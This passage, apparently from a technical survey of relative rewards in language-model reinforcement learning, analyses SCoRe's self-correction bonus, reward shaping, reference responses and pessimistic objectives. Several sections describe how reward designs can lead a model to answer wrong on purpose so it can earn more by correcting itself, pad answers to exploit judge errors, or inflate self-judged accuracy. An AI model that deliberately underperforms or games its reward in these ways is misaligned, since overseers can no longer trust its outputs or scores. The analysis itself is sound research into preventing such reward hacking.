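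r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α) · r₁ + (1 + α) · r₂

If α is greater than 1, the first answer's weight is negative.

| First answer | Second answer | Total, α = 0 | Total, α = 2 | Total, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 | −9 |

With α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total reward of 3, while two right answers earn only 2. A model that could solve the problem on its first attempt would therefore earn more on average by answering wrong first, as long as it corrected the mistake more than two thirds of the time. With α = 10, correcting 19% of such mistakes would be enough. Training can produce this behavior without the model planning it, because it reinforces whatever first answers tend to precede high totals.

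Honest mistakes are hard to repair, which weakens the incentive to get the first answer wrong. SCoRe's final model kept 97.7% of its right first answers and repaired 14.5% of its wrong ones. At those rates and with α = 10, a right first answer leads to a slightly higher average total reward (1.74) than a wrong one (1.60). But a mistake on a problem the model knows how to solve should be much easier to repair, so the total reward would encourage mistakes of that kind.

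In all their main SCoRe experiments, Kumar and colleagues instead credited each attempt only with its own immediate reward. The first answer therefore gets r₁, and training doesn't reward the model for getting it wrong. Consistent with this, first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

With credit assigned this way, r₁ is already fixed when the model writes its second answer, so −10r₁ acts as a baseline and the average update is the same as for a reward of 11r₂. In effect, the bonus makes the second answer's reward eleven times as large relative to the first answer's reward and the KL penalty. It gives the model as much incentive to repair wrong answers as to keep right ones, although the team describes it as a heavy penalty for spoiling right answers. After a right first answer, the second answer's reward is 1 if right and −10 if wrong. After a wrong first answer, it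 is 11 if right and 0 if wrong, so the difference is 11 in both cases.

The baseline may still reduce noise, because the first answer's score predicts the second's well. At the final model's rates, 11r₂ averages 10.7 after a correct first answer and 1.6 after a wrong one, close to the 10 and 0 that the bonus subtracts. The experiment without the bonus removed both the baseline and the extra weight, so we can't tell from it which one helped.

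The choice of checkpoint could still have introduced the incentive, since the team kept the one with the highest training reward. If that reward included the bonus, a model that went from 50% to 60% would score higher (2.1) than one that went from 62% to 65% (1.57).

### Holding the first attempt steady or blocking its credit

The simplest remedy is to freeze the model that writes first attempts, as PIT did, but the first answers then stop improving.

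A KL penalty on the first attempt is a looser version of the same remedy, but a large enough reward can overcome it. Suppose the second answer is always right, α = 2 and both attempts receive the total reward. A wrong first answer then earns one point more than a right one. With a KL weight of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a wrong first answer by e^10, or about 22,000. This would raise a first-answer error rate of 1% to more than 99%. SCoRe's first stage avoids this problem because its reward doesn't contain r₁.

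Blocking credit, as SCoRe does in its second stage, leaves the first attempt free to improve. The cost is that the first attempt earns nothing for making the second one easier, for example by setting out its steps clearly. Kumar and colleagues also tried passing 80% of the second attempt's reward back to the first, with α = 1. The first attempt's credit was then

r₁ + 0.8 · [r₂ + (r₂ − r₁)] = 0.2r₁ + 1.6r₂

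The first attempt receives a reward of 1.8 when both answers are right and 1.6 when only the second is. This gave the policy no incentive to get the first answer wrong, but it again learned not to correct itself.

*ScRPO* (2025) withholds credit in a different way. It puts the model's earlier wrong answer in a new prompt and prompts the model to reflect and try again. If the new answer is right, only the reflection gets credit.

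*Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to attempt a task, reflect on the attempt and edit a list of tips for the next attempt. The reward for the reflection and the edit depends on how well a new attempt goes with the edited tips. The method compares each reflection only with others on the same attempt, so the quality of the attempt cancels out, and a useful reflection on a failed attempt can still earn a positive advantage.

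On AppWorld, a set of tasks for AI agents, a model trained only to attempt tasks solved fewer in eight successive attempts with its own tips than in eight independent attempts without tips. The model that Kim and colleagues trained in all three roles did better than those independent attempts.

### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning had a similar problem long before language models. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist extra reward for progress towards a goal. The cyclist learned to collect that reward by riding in circles, without reaching the goal.

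Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add such rewards safely. Choose a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number. For a language model, the state is the prompt and everything written so far. Each step from a state s to the next state s' then earns an extra

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole episode, these terms cancel in pairs. With γ = 1, only Φ(end) − Φ(start) remains. If Φ(end) is always zero, every response to a prompt gets the same extra amount, so the best policy doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other bonus based on steps between states is safe in every environment, unless one assumes more about the environment or the reward.

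The guarantee requires that the bonus use the same discount factor as the original task and that Φ(end) not depend on what the model wrote. The potential should also stay fixed during training. *Length Value Model* (2026), which builds a potential from a prediction of how much text remains, warns that the guarantee no longer directly applies if the predictor changes along with the policy. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 extension by Devlin and Kudenko that allows Φ to change if each step subtracts the old state's potential as it was when the model left that state and adds the new state's potential as it was when the model reached it. But if Φ depends on the learner's own parameters, this extension doesn't establish that the best policy for the original task stays the same.

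SCoRe's bonus looks like potential-based shaping with Φ = αr, but it starts only at the second attempt, and the potential at the end isn't zero. The table shows how removing these differences changes the total reward, with α = 2 and γ = 1.

| First answer | Second answer | No bonus | Bonus on the second attempt | Bonus on both attempts | Potential set to zero at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
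| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The bonus on both attempts gives the prompt a score of zero, so a correct first answer also counts as progress and earns a bonus of 2. This removes the incentive to give a wrong first answer. The total is now r₁ + 3r₂, which still gives the second answer more weight than the original reward did. Setting the final potential to zero restores the original totals.

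The bonuses from the second attempt onwards add up to α times the difference between the last score and the first. However many attempts the model makes, it gains nothing by spoiling a later answer and then repairing it. The only loophole is to make the first attempt worse, which increases the total bonus.

Potential-based shaping can't make self-correction the best strategy if it wasn't already, because it is designed to leave the best policy unchanged. It may help or slow learning. SCoRe's bonus, however, changes the objective. With γ = 0, the shaping formula gives only −Φ(s), which here is the −αr₁ part of the bonus. The αr₂ part is an additional reward for the second answer.

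The condition on the final potential is easy to overlook. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) applies shaping to a model's reasoning and finds that the shaping terms add up to a bonus for the final response. A bonus that differs between responses can change which one is best.

### Rewarding different kinds of revision

The difference r₂ − r₁ is zero whenever a revision leaves the answer's correctness unchanged, however much effort it wasted. Han, Di and colleagues (2026) found in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* that more than 90% of revisions by current reasoning models did not change whether the answer was correct. Their own models write an answer, judge whether it is right, and revise it only if they judge it wrong.

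Training again has two stages. The first rewards right initial answers and accurate self-judgement, and doesn't update the model on the text of its revisions. The second rewards a right final answer with 1 and adds a separate amount for each kind of revision. Leaving out a reward for correct formatting, the totals are:

| First answer | Revision | Added amount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | None | 0 | 1.0 |
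| Wrong | Repaired | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Right | Needless | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | None | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Unrepaired | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Right | Harmful | −0.5 | −0.5 |

This stage updates the model on everything it wrote, so the reward for a revision also affects the first answer. The model still has no incentive to start with a wrong answer, because a corrected answer earns 0.9 and a right first answer earns 1. Han and colleagues describe their scheme as rewarding successful corrections, but they added a negative amount for each one. With a positive amount, the model would have earned more by correcting a wrong first answer than by getting it right the first time.

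The scheme may have a different loophole. The second stage no longer rewards accurate self-judgement, and a model that judges its answer wrong must revise it to earn the formatting reward. If the first answer is wrong and the model has less than a 25% chance of correcting it, revising it earns a negative reward on average. The model would then earn more by judging the wrong answer correct and stopping.

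Across eight benchmarks, the method beat the best competing method by 1.3 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 0.7 points with the 3-billion-parameter version and 0.8 points with Llama 3.1 8B. It also cut the length of the smaller Qwen model's answers to MATH problems by nearly half. The second stage raised average scores by 0.8 to 5.0 points over the first. Han and colleagues compared their staged training with a single stage that rewarded only the final answer. Because the two differed in both staging and rewards, it is unclear how much the revision rewards contributed.

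### Crediting each attempt for what it adds

Another approach measures how much an attempt adds to the chance of eventually solving the problem. *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that gets up to K attempts, is told after each one whether it was right, and stops when it succeeds. The goal is to solve the problem by the last attempt.

Crediting every attempt with the final outcome is correct on average but noisy, because a wrong first answer gets full credit whenever the second is right. If each attempt is credited with its own result instead, early attempts get too much weight.

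Suppose the first attempt solves 60% of problems, and the second attempt solves half of the rest. The model then solves 80% of problems in total. Raising the first attempt's success rate by one point raises this total by 0.5 points, because the second attempt would have solved half of those problems anyway. Raising the second attempt's success rate by one point adds 0.4 points, because only 40% of problems reach a second attempt. Rewarding each attempt for its own result gives them weights of 1 and 0.4, so the first attempt gets twice the weight it should.

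Ildiz and colleagues correct this by multiplying each attempt's advantage by the chance that all later attempts would fail, which they estimate from the other attempts in the group. Here, that chance is 0.5 for the first attempt. Their method never rewards a wrong first answer more than a right one.

They prove that the corrected update is right on average if each attempt depends only on the problem and the number of the attempt. Under this assumption, the second attempt can't use anything in the first, so the proof covers trying again from scratch but not correcting an earlier answer.

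One of their experiments suggests that the method can work without this assumption. The model has to find a path through a network in which one of two states near the end, chosen at random, is a trap. Guessing independently on each of two attempts succeeds 75% of the time. To do better, the model has to learn from its first failure which state to avoid. Training stalled at about 75% under all three methods, but the calibrated method got past that level sooner than the other two.

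With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH, the calibrated method also solved the most problems within two attempts, mainly because of better second attempts. Crediting each attempt with its own result led to fewer attempts, which may be preferable if computation is limited. The MATH comparison used one training run per method. On small mazes, with five runs per method, the calibrated method learned faster, but all three methods ended up solving nearly every maze.

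### Revising without a reward for the gain

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation*, train a model to revise a harness, the program that organises another model's calls and tool use. The model reads the current harness and a report on its performance, then writes an edit. The reward is the revised harness's score on a set of questions, plus a small amount for edits that run. It doesn't subtract the old harness's score, and under GRPO doing so would make no difference.

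On 21 families of reasoning tasks that were absent from training, the untrained model averaged 0.32 after one revision. After supervised training and reinforcement learning, it averaged 0.62. A much larger model, which had supplied the examples for the supervised stage, averaged 0.56.

When the model revises a harness repeatedly, each revision becomes the reference for the next. Zhang and colleagues compared training on single revisions with training on sequences of them. On the reasoning tasks, training on sequences gave better final results when questions were in the standard format and worse results when the format was altered. The two methods performed nearly the same on questions that require combining several documents. A model trained only to revise the original harness could also keep improving its own revisions. On MuSiQue, a question set not used in training, it answered 15% of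 questions correctly on average after one revision and 27% after ten rounds.

Even when training on sequences of revisions, the team rewarded each revision only for its own immediate score. The model therefore couldn't gain reward by leaving a poor harness for the next round, but it also got no reward for an edit that made later improvements easier. Practice on later revisions added little in this experiment, which didn't test whether sharing credit between rounds would help.

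## Choosing the reference response and replacing it

When training only subtracts the reference's score, the choice of reference affects the noise in training but not its goal. When a judge compares each response with the reference, the choice also determines how often the rewards differ, and so how much the model can learn. A reference that suits the model at the start may be useless a few hundred steps later.

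### How strong the reference should be

Suppose a response earns 1 for beating the reference and 0 for losing, and the policy's responses win with probability p. The variance of this reward is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose responses all earn the same reward. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, give the chance of this, which for eight independent results is

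p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

| Win probability | Reward variance | All eight lose | All eight win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 43.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0% | 43.0% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0% | 85.1% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability p that a policy response beats the reference is 0.02 when the reference scores 3.9 points higher. With groups of 64, the chance that every response in a group loses would be only 27%, but these groups take eight times as much generation and judging as groups of 8.

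GRPO's division by the standard deviation recovers part of the lost signal in mixed groups. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) shows that it makes the average update proportional to the square root of p(1 − p) instead of p(1 − p). At p = 0.02, the update is then 28% of its size at p = 0.5, instead of 8%. But the division does this by amplifying rare wins. In a group of eight responses with one win, the win gets an advantage of +2.65 and each loss gets −0.38. If the judge wrongly declares a win in 2% of comparisons, a policy that never beats the reference still has p = 0.02, and each of these large positive advantages reinforces a response that was wrongly judged a win.

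An even split isn't enough by itself, because a judge that picks at random also produces one. Close comparisons are also hard to judge. In *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compared pieces of creative writing that experts had graded from 1 to 5. It picked the better piece 55.1% of the time when the grades differed by one and 63.5% of the time when they differed by two. A reference about as good as the policy's responses gives the most varied rewards, but verdicts on such close pairs can be unreliable.

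The same trade-off appears when researchers rank models by comparing them with a common opponent. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried each of 22 models as the opponent on Arena-Hard. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, the strongest model, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model, so those prompts didn't help rank the others. The ranking produced with o3 as the opponent had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from comparing all pairs of models, compared with 0.96 when the opponent was the mid-strength Gemma 3 27B.

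*Elo-Evolve* directly tested how the choice of reference response affects training. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO in separate runs, each against stored answers from one other model. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates after 500 steps.

| Source of the reference | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.4 | 33.6 |
| None (absolute reward) | 49.0 | 37.4 |
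| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48.2 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51.2 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.8 | 31.9 |

With the length correction, the smallest model did as well as a reference as the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, and none of these references beat the absolute reward. The smallest model looked too weak only in the uncorrected win rates. The training rule may explain part of this difference. A response earned nothing if it was more than 300 words longer than the reference, so a reference model with longer answers also allowed the policy to write more.

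*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) likewise found only small differences on mathematics problems between ways of choosing opponents. Gradually harder opponents gave 87.8% accuracy, and concentrating on those furthest from the model's own level gave 86.1%. The strength of the reference clearly matters when nearly every comparison has the same result, but these experiments give little reason to look for its exact optimum.

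### A teacher's report in QUEST

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to search the web and write research reports. They had trouble first with absolute scores and then with a reference that was too strong. Their first judge read one report at a time and marked each rubric criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. About half of the scores were close to 1, so they barely distinguished good reports from poor ones.

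The team then had a teacher model write a report for each task and gave the agent a reward of 1 for beating that report, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The agent lost nearly every time, so almost every reward was 0.

The final design keeps a strong reference but measures how far behind it the agent is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the reference report. During reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reads both reports and gives each a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion. Weighted averages of these scores give J for the agent's report and J_ref for the reference. The comparison score is

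J / (J + J_ref)

The training program converts this score into five reward levels. The middle column shows what they mean if the reference averages 8 out of 10.

| Comparison score | Agent's average score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 8.0 or more | 1 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 7.2 to 8.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 6.5 to 7.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 5.9 to 6.5 | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | Below 5.9 | 0 |

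Eight reports that all lose can now earn four different rewards. The agent also had a head start because its earlier supervised training on such tasks used only reports with a comparison score of at least 0.475.

The reward scale stops at equality with the reference, so a report slightly better than the reference gets the same reward as one far better. Up to a quarter of the total reward depends on whether the cited pages support the report's claims. Once every report in a group matches the reference, only this part of the reward can still differ between reports, and GRPO enlarges those differences to full-sized advantages. Adding reward levels above 0.5 would let the agent keep learning to write better reports.

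The finished 35-billion-parameter agent scored 48.2 on DeepResearch Bench, against 47.0 for OpenAI's research agent. The four main criteria in the training rubrics come from that benchmark, which probably raised its score. In a blind test on 100 tasks, four people ranked reports from four systems. QUEST's average rank was 2.29, behind newer OpenAI and Google agents at 1.83 and 2.09 but far ahead of the open-weight Tongyi agent at 3.79.

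Xie and colleagues abandoned the first two scoring rules in preliminary tests, so no full training run compares all three. They also checked how much the final scores depend on the judge. A 20-billion-parameter judge ranked three reports in the same order as the training judge on 28 of 45 tasks, and most disagreements involved reports with close scores.

### When the policy outgrows its reference

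A policy learns as little from its comparisons when it wins 98% of them as when it wins 2%. Ellison and colleagues describe the same effect with a checker that marks answers right or wrong. As a model's success rate on a problem rises from 55% to 92%, the chance that all eight of its answers earn the same reward rises from 1% to 51%. In *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), another 443 prompts had stopped giving a useful signal by step 80 of training.

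With a checker, the difficulty of a problem is fixed, so the trainer has to find other problems or use the old ones differently. Ellison and colleagues chose problems that they predicted would give mixed results later in training. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised the share of groups with mixed results from 45.8% to 60.7% and average accuracy on mathematics from 37.7% to 39.5%. With a reference response, the trainer can keep the prompt and replace that response.

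*A-RSI* (2026) decides when to refresh its training material by monitoring how many prompts still produce nonzero advantages and how accurate the answers are. The same two measurements could be used to decide when to replace the reference. Both are necessary because a group has zero advantages whether every response beats the reference or every response loses to it. In the second case, the policy needs an easier reference, not a harder one.

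Zhao and colleagues automated the replacement. They gave each opponent an Elo rating and raised the policy's rating as it won. For each prompt, the program drew a stored answer, usually from an opponent rated close to the policy. After 500 steps, the policy's AlpacaEval win rate was 51.2%, or 38.0% corrected for length. That was the best corrected result at that point, but it was only 0.6 points above the result with the absolute reward, well within sampling error.

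Matching opponents too narrowly hurt the policy's AlpacaEval results. In one run, the program almost always chose the opponent with the closest rating. The policy reached the highest final rating of any setting, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 50.8% to 43.6% at step 900. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to a decline in the main opponent, Qwen3 8B, but that opponent couldn't have declined, because the team generated all the opponents' answers before training. The scores they cite for the decline belong to a policy trained against Qwen3 8B. More likely, the policy learned ways to beat one set of answers that didn't help elsewhere.

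### Where references come from

The source of a reference determines more than its strength.

| Source | Cost | How it ages | Errors it can pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | One stored response per prompt | Becomes too easy as the policy improves | Faults that the policy already has |
| Human writer | Paid writing time for every prompt | Stays fixed, and the policy may surpass it | The writer's mistakes and habits of style |
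| Stronger teacher | One stored response per prompt from a more expensive model | Lasts longest, but may be unbeatable at first | The teacher's false claims and habits of style |
| Best answer so far | Comparisons to find it | Becomes too easy unless the program keeps updating it | Whatever the judge overrates |
| Current policy | No extra writing if the sample is already in the group | Stays current | Faults common to the whole group |

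An error in the reference makes it easier to beat if the judge detects the error, but otherwise the judge may mark down a correct response for contradicting the reference. A teacher's errors are especially hard to detect when the teacher has more knowledge than the judge. *QUEST* reduced this risk a little by dropping 271 of 2,498 open-ended tasks because their reference reports scored poorly.

Samples from the starting model take little compute to generate, which is why contrastive rewards used them. They are also about as good as the policy's own responses when training begins. But if they are poor, almost any response can beat them. *OneReward* (2025), which trains image generators, warns that such easy comparisons may lead to reward hacking.

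Training can use human answers as opponents, rewarding the policy for beating them, or as targets for the policy to imitate. SPIN, an earlier method, uses human answers as the target and the model's previous version as the opponent. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), SPIN provably converges to the distribution of its training data, so if that data consists of human answers, the model learns to match them but not to surpass them.

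Keeping the highest-scoring answer so far as the reference favours answers that the judge overrates. In the running example, the padded answer has the highest score, 9, so it would become the reference. Almost no answer could then beat it except one with even more effective padding. The better answer, with a score of 3, would have a win probability of 0.0025, and in a group of eight such answers, all eight would lose 98% of the time.

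*OneReward* takes its references from a copy of the policy whose parameters are a running average of the policy's past parameters. This copy improves more slowly than the policy, whereas a fixed reference doesn't improve at all. Using the copy as the reference model also saves the memory a separate one would take.

### A random member of the group

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) take the reference from the current policy's own responses. They trained 32-billion-parameter models for creative writing, mostly in Chinese. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of 16 responses, and the program picks one at random as the reference. A pairwise judge compares each response with the reference, writing a critique and scoring both. A response gets an advantage of +1 if it scores higher than the reference and −1 otherwise. The program uses these values directly, without subtracting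 the group's mean.

Jia and colleagues considered using the best response, or at least a relatively good one, from an earlier group as the reference. They rejected this because the policy improves during training and would soon be competing with an outdated, weaker answer. They also argued that finding the best response would require a separate model that scores responses one at a time. A tournament weakens the second argument, since it can find a winner from pairwise verdicts alone. They report no experiment comparing a random reference with a fixed one.

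A random reference gives a win probability of about 0.5 on average, but the probability varies between groups. Suppose the reference is one of nine responses and the judge ranks them consistently. The other eight all lose if the reference is the best and all win if it is the worst, so one of these outcomes happens 22% of the time (two in nine). The first table's figure of under 1% applies only when each response has an even chance against the reference in its group.

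*Writing-Zero* discards a prompt if the numbers of wins and losses against the reference differ by more than 60% of the group's size. With 16 responses, a consistent judge and no ties, it keeps the prompt only if the reference ranks between fifth and thirteenth, counting the reference itself as a loss. It would then discard 44% of prompts.

The team compared this method with GRPO using an absolute reward model. They trained Writing-Zero from a pretrained model and Writing-R1 from a fine-tuned one. WritingBench is a public benchmark. The in-house test uses a reward model the team trained on human preferences for the same test prompts.

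| Starting model | Reward | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | No training | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Pretrained | Absolute | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pretrained | Random reference | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned | No training | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned | Absolute | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned | Random reference | 8.68 | 3.93 |

Which reward scores higher depends on the test. Jia and colleagues dismiss the score of 8.87 because that model had begun to write largely unreadable text, which suggests that a model can easily score well on WritingBench with bad writing. In a human evaluation on 166 prompts, people preferred Writing-R1 on 47, its starting model on 13, and neither on the rest. They preferred Writing-R1 to the fine-tuned model trained with the absolute reward by 28 to 18, a margin that could be due to chance.

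The pairwise judge was less accurate than the absolute reward model, so judge accuracy doesn't explain the gains. On the team's two writing tests, the pairwise judge agreed with human preferences on 57.5% and 54.8% of pairs, against 64.7% and 62.8% for the reward model. The pairwise comparison, the limit of ±1 on each advantage and the moving reference could all have contributed to the gains.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* tested two methods: comparing responses with one random reference and comparing all pairs. Making more comparisons improved results on hard prompts but made little difference on others.

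### What a moving reference no longer shows

If the reference always comes from the current policy, the average win rate stays near 50% whether the policy improves or gets worse. For example, if the policy's typical score rises by two points during training, its win probability against a response from the starting model goes from 0.50 to 0.88. If the score falls by two points, that probability drops to 0.12. Against a response from the current policy, the win probability is 0.50 in both cases.

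In *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026), two versions of a training method for a card game both produced players that improved against a frozen earlier player. When these players faced each other, the difference between them kept fluctuating around zero, so those matches alone would not have shown the progress. Jia and colleagues needed their in-house reward model for a similar reason, to track the policy's performance during training.

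*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) separates the reference policy in the KL penalty from the "challenger", the source of responses the policy has to beat. A fixed challenger is an outside standard, but if the challenger moves, the policy's current behaviour becomes the standard and only the comparisons matter.

When the reference changes during training, a policy can keep beating it without improving overall. Under the cyclic preferences described earlier, a policy that always switches to an answer that beats its current one will go from the plain answer to the better one, then to the padded one, and back to the plain one.

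For one model with a moving challenger and a vanishing KL penalty, Vojnović identifies the solution as a maximal lottery, a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. If all three preferences in the cycle are equally strong, this mixture gives each answer a third of the time. Average true quality is then 2, the same as before training.

The judge still provides outside information, unless the policy is its own judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, in a format that suppressed written reasoning. The share of answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but a hidden check against the known solutions showed that accuracy stayed near 20%. The model judged one answer at a time, but comparing two wrong answers wouldn't have revealed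 the right one either.

It helped to give the judge a standard that didn't depend on the policy's answer. Zhou's judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when asked to recompute the solution while checking an answer, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own solution first.

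## What relative rewards do and do not prevent in reward hacking

A new answer has to beat the reference response, but a reward model or judge still determines whether it does. How well a relative reward prevents reward hacking depends on which of the scorer's errors the comparison removes.

### Shared errors and specific errors

A reward model's score for an answer can be split into three parts:

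r(x,y) = q(x,y) + c(x) + e(x,y)

Here q is the answer's true quality, c is an error shared by all answers to the prompt, and e is an error specific to this answer. Subtracting the reference's score gives

r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref) = [q(x,y) − q(x,y_ref)] + [e(x,y) − e(x,y_ref)]

The shared error disappears, but the errors specific to the reference and to the new answer remain. Of these two, the policy can change only the new answer's error. The table shows the running example with a shared error of 5 added.

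| Response | True quality | Shared error | Specific error | Score | Score minus the reference's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (the reference) | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Better | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Padded | 1 | 5 | 8 | 14 | 7 |

Subtraction removes the 5, which didn't affect the ranking, and keeps the 8, which puts the padded answer first.

Selecting for high scores also selects for large specific errors. Suppose quality and specific error vary independently across the policy's answers, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 100 answers then has an average score of about 3.5, and half of that is error. A randomly chosen reference has an average specific error of 0, so subtracting its score does not, on average, reduce the error in the highest score.

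Comparing a response with a reference does help when the judge scores everything too high, because the error is mostly common to both. Xie and colleagues suspected that *QUEST*'s first judge gave inflated scores because it had nothing to compare the reports with.

Subtracting the reference's reward can also cancel an error in the reward model if the new answer has the same flaw to the same degree. Suppose a reward model adds one point for every 50 words. Against a 200-word reference, a 200-word answer gains nothing from its length, but a 400-word answer gains four points. The policy controls the length of its answer, so the subtraction doesn't remove the incentive to pad. Contrastive rewards have this limitation, and PAR reduces how much reward the error can add but doesn't remove the error. If the policy also writes the reference, it may increase its reward by making that first attempt worse.

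### The worst plausible reward function

A reference can do more when training takes account of many possible reward functions instead of trusting one. A limited set of human comparisons fits many functions about equally well, and they can disagree widely about answers that labelers rarely saw. A cautious approach is to collect all the plausible functions in a set R and choose the policy with the best worst-case gain:

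max over π, min over r in R of the average of r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref)

Subtracting the reference's score can change which policy is best here, because the minimum is taken over reward functions and the reference's score is constant only for a fixed reward function.

Suppose two functions fit the labels equally well. Function A is the running example's reward model, and function B is the true quality plus 10. Both score the better answer one point above the plain one, as the labels require, but they differ on the padded answer, which the labelers never saw.

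| | Plain (the reference) | Better | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function A | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Function B | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Lowest gain over the reference | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Maximising the lowest score selects the padded answer. Function B's penalty for the padding has no effect, because the arbitrary 10 points keep all of B's scores above A's. Maximising the lowest gain selects the better answer, whatever constant we add to either function.

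*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) uses this objective to learn from stored comparisons. Its set R contains every candidate reward function that makes the labelers' choices nearly as probable as the best-fitting one. The paper subtracts the reference's reward because comparisons don't fix the reward's zero point, as the example illustrates.

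The objective also guarantees that, if the true reward function is in R, the chosen policy does no worse on average than the reference responses. The reference policy, meaning the source of those responses, has zero gain over itself under every function in R. The chosen policy has the best worst-case gain, so its gain is at least zero under every function in R, including the true one.

This argument assumes that the labelers' choices follow a formula such as Bradley-Terry and that the true reward function is among the candidates. R must be large enough to include that function, which the theorem ensures with high probability. The program must also find the best policy exactly, and the policies it chooses from must include one that imitates the references. Zhan and colleagues note that this search is computationally hard in general and suggest a more practical approximation. If the program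 estimates the references' average reward from a sample, the guarantee loosens by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows.

A guarantee that the chosen policy does no worse than the reference is weak, because a copy of the reference would satisfy it. Zhan and colleagues also bound how far the chosen policy can fall short of any other target policy. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, and depends on how well the comparisons cover the differences between the target and the reference. It is zero when the target and the reference are identical, because there are no differences to cover.

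Learning from comparisons of whole sequences can fail even when the data cover each step of an answer separately. Zhan and colleagues prove this by constructing cases where a target policy takes each step at most C times as often as it appears in the data, but produces a whole sequence of H steps C^H times as often. With C = 2 and H = 20, that is about a million times as often.

More fundamentally, the guarantee covers only the reward function that the labels reflect. If labelers prefer padded answers, every plausible reward function will favour padding, so optimizing for the worst case among them does not prevent it.

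### Relative pessimism when rewards are known

*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) used a similar subtraction for control problems in which the stored data include numerical rewards. The reference is the behaviour policy, which generated the data. A critic is trained to value actions in a way that fits the data but rates the new policy as low as possible relative to the behaviour policy. The new policy is then trained to do well under that valuation. A parameter β sets how strongly the critic must fit the data.

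Cheng and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy for every β ≥ 0. The proof again relies on the fact that any policy's gain over itself is zero. It assumes unlimited data, exact optimisation, a critic that can represent the true values, and a set of possible policies that includes the behaviour policy. At β = 0 the method ignores the rewards and just imitates the behaviour policy, so the guarantee alone doesn't imply improvement.

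Without the subtraction, the method would maximise the policy's own worst-case value, an approach Cheng and colleagues call absolute pessimism. This approach is guaranteed to match the behaviour policy only if β is well chosen. In one of their control tasks, the relative version outperformed the behaviour policy for β from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version did so only for a narrow range of β.

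Zhan and colleagues call the resemblance between the two methods superficial, because Cheng and colleagues already know the rewards and use subtraction to make their method safe across settings of β.

### Worst-case gains in language-model training

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, made the worst case easy to compute for a language model. A reward model's last step multiplies a list of numbers describing the answer, its features, by a list of weights. Their method, AdvPO, treats only these weights as uncertain. The worst-case gain over the references is then

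estimated gain − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

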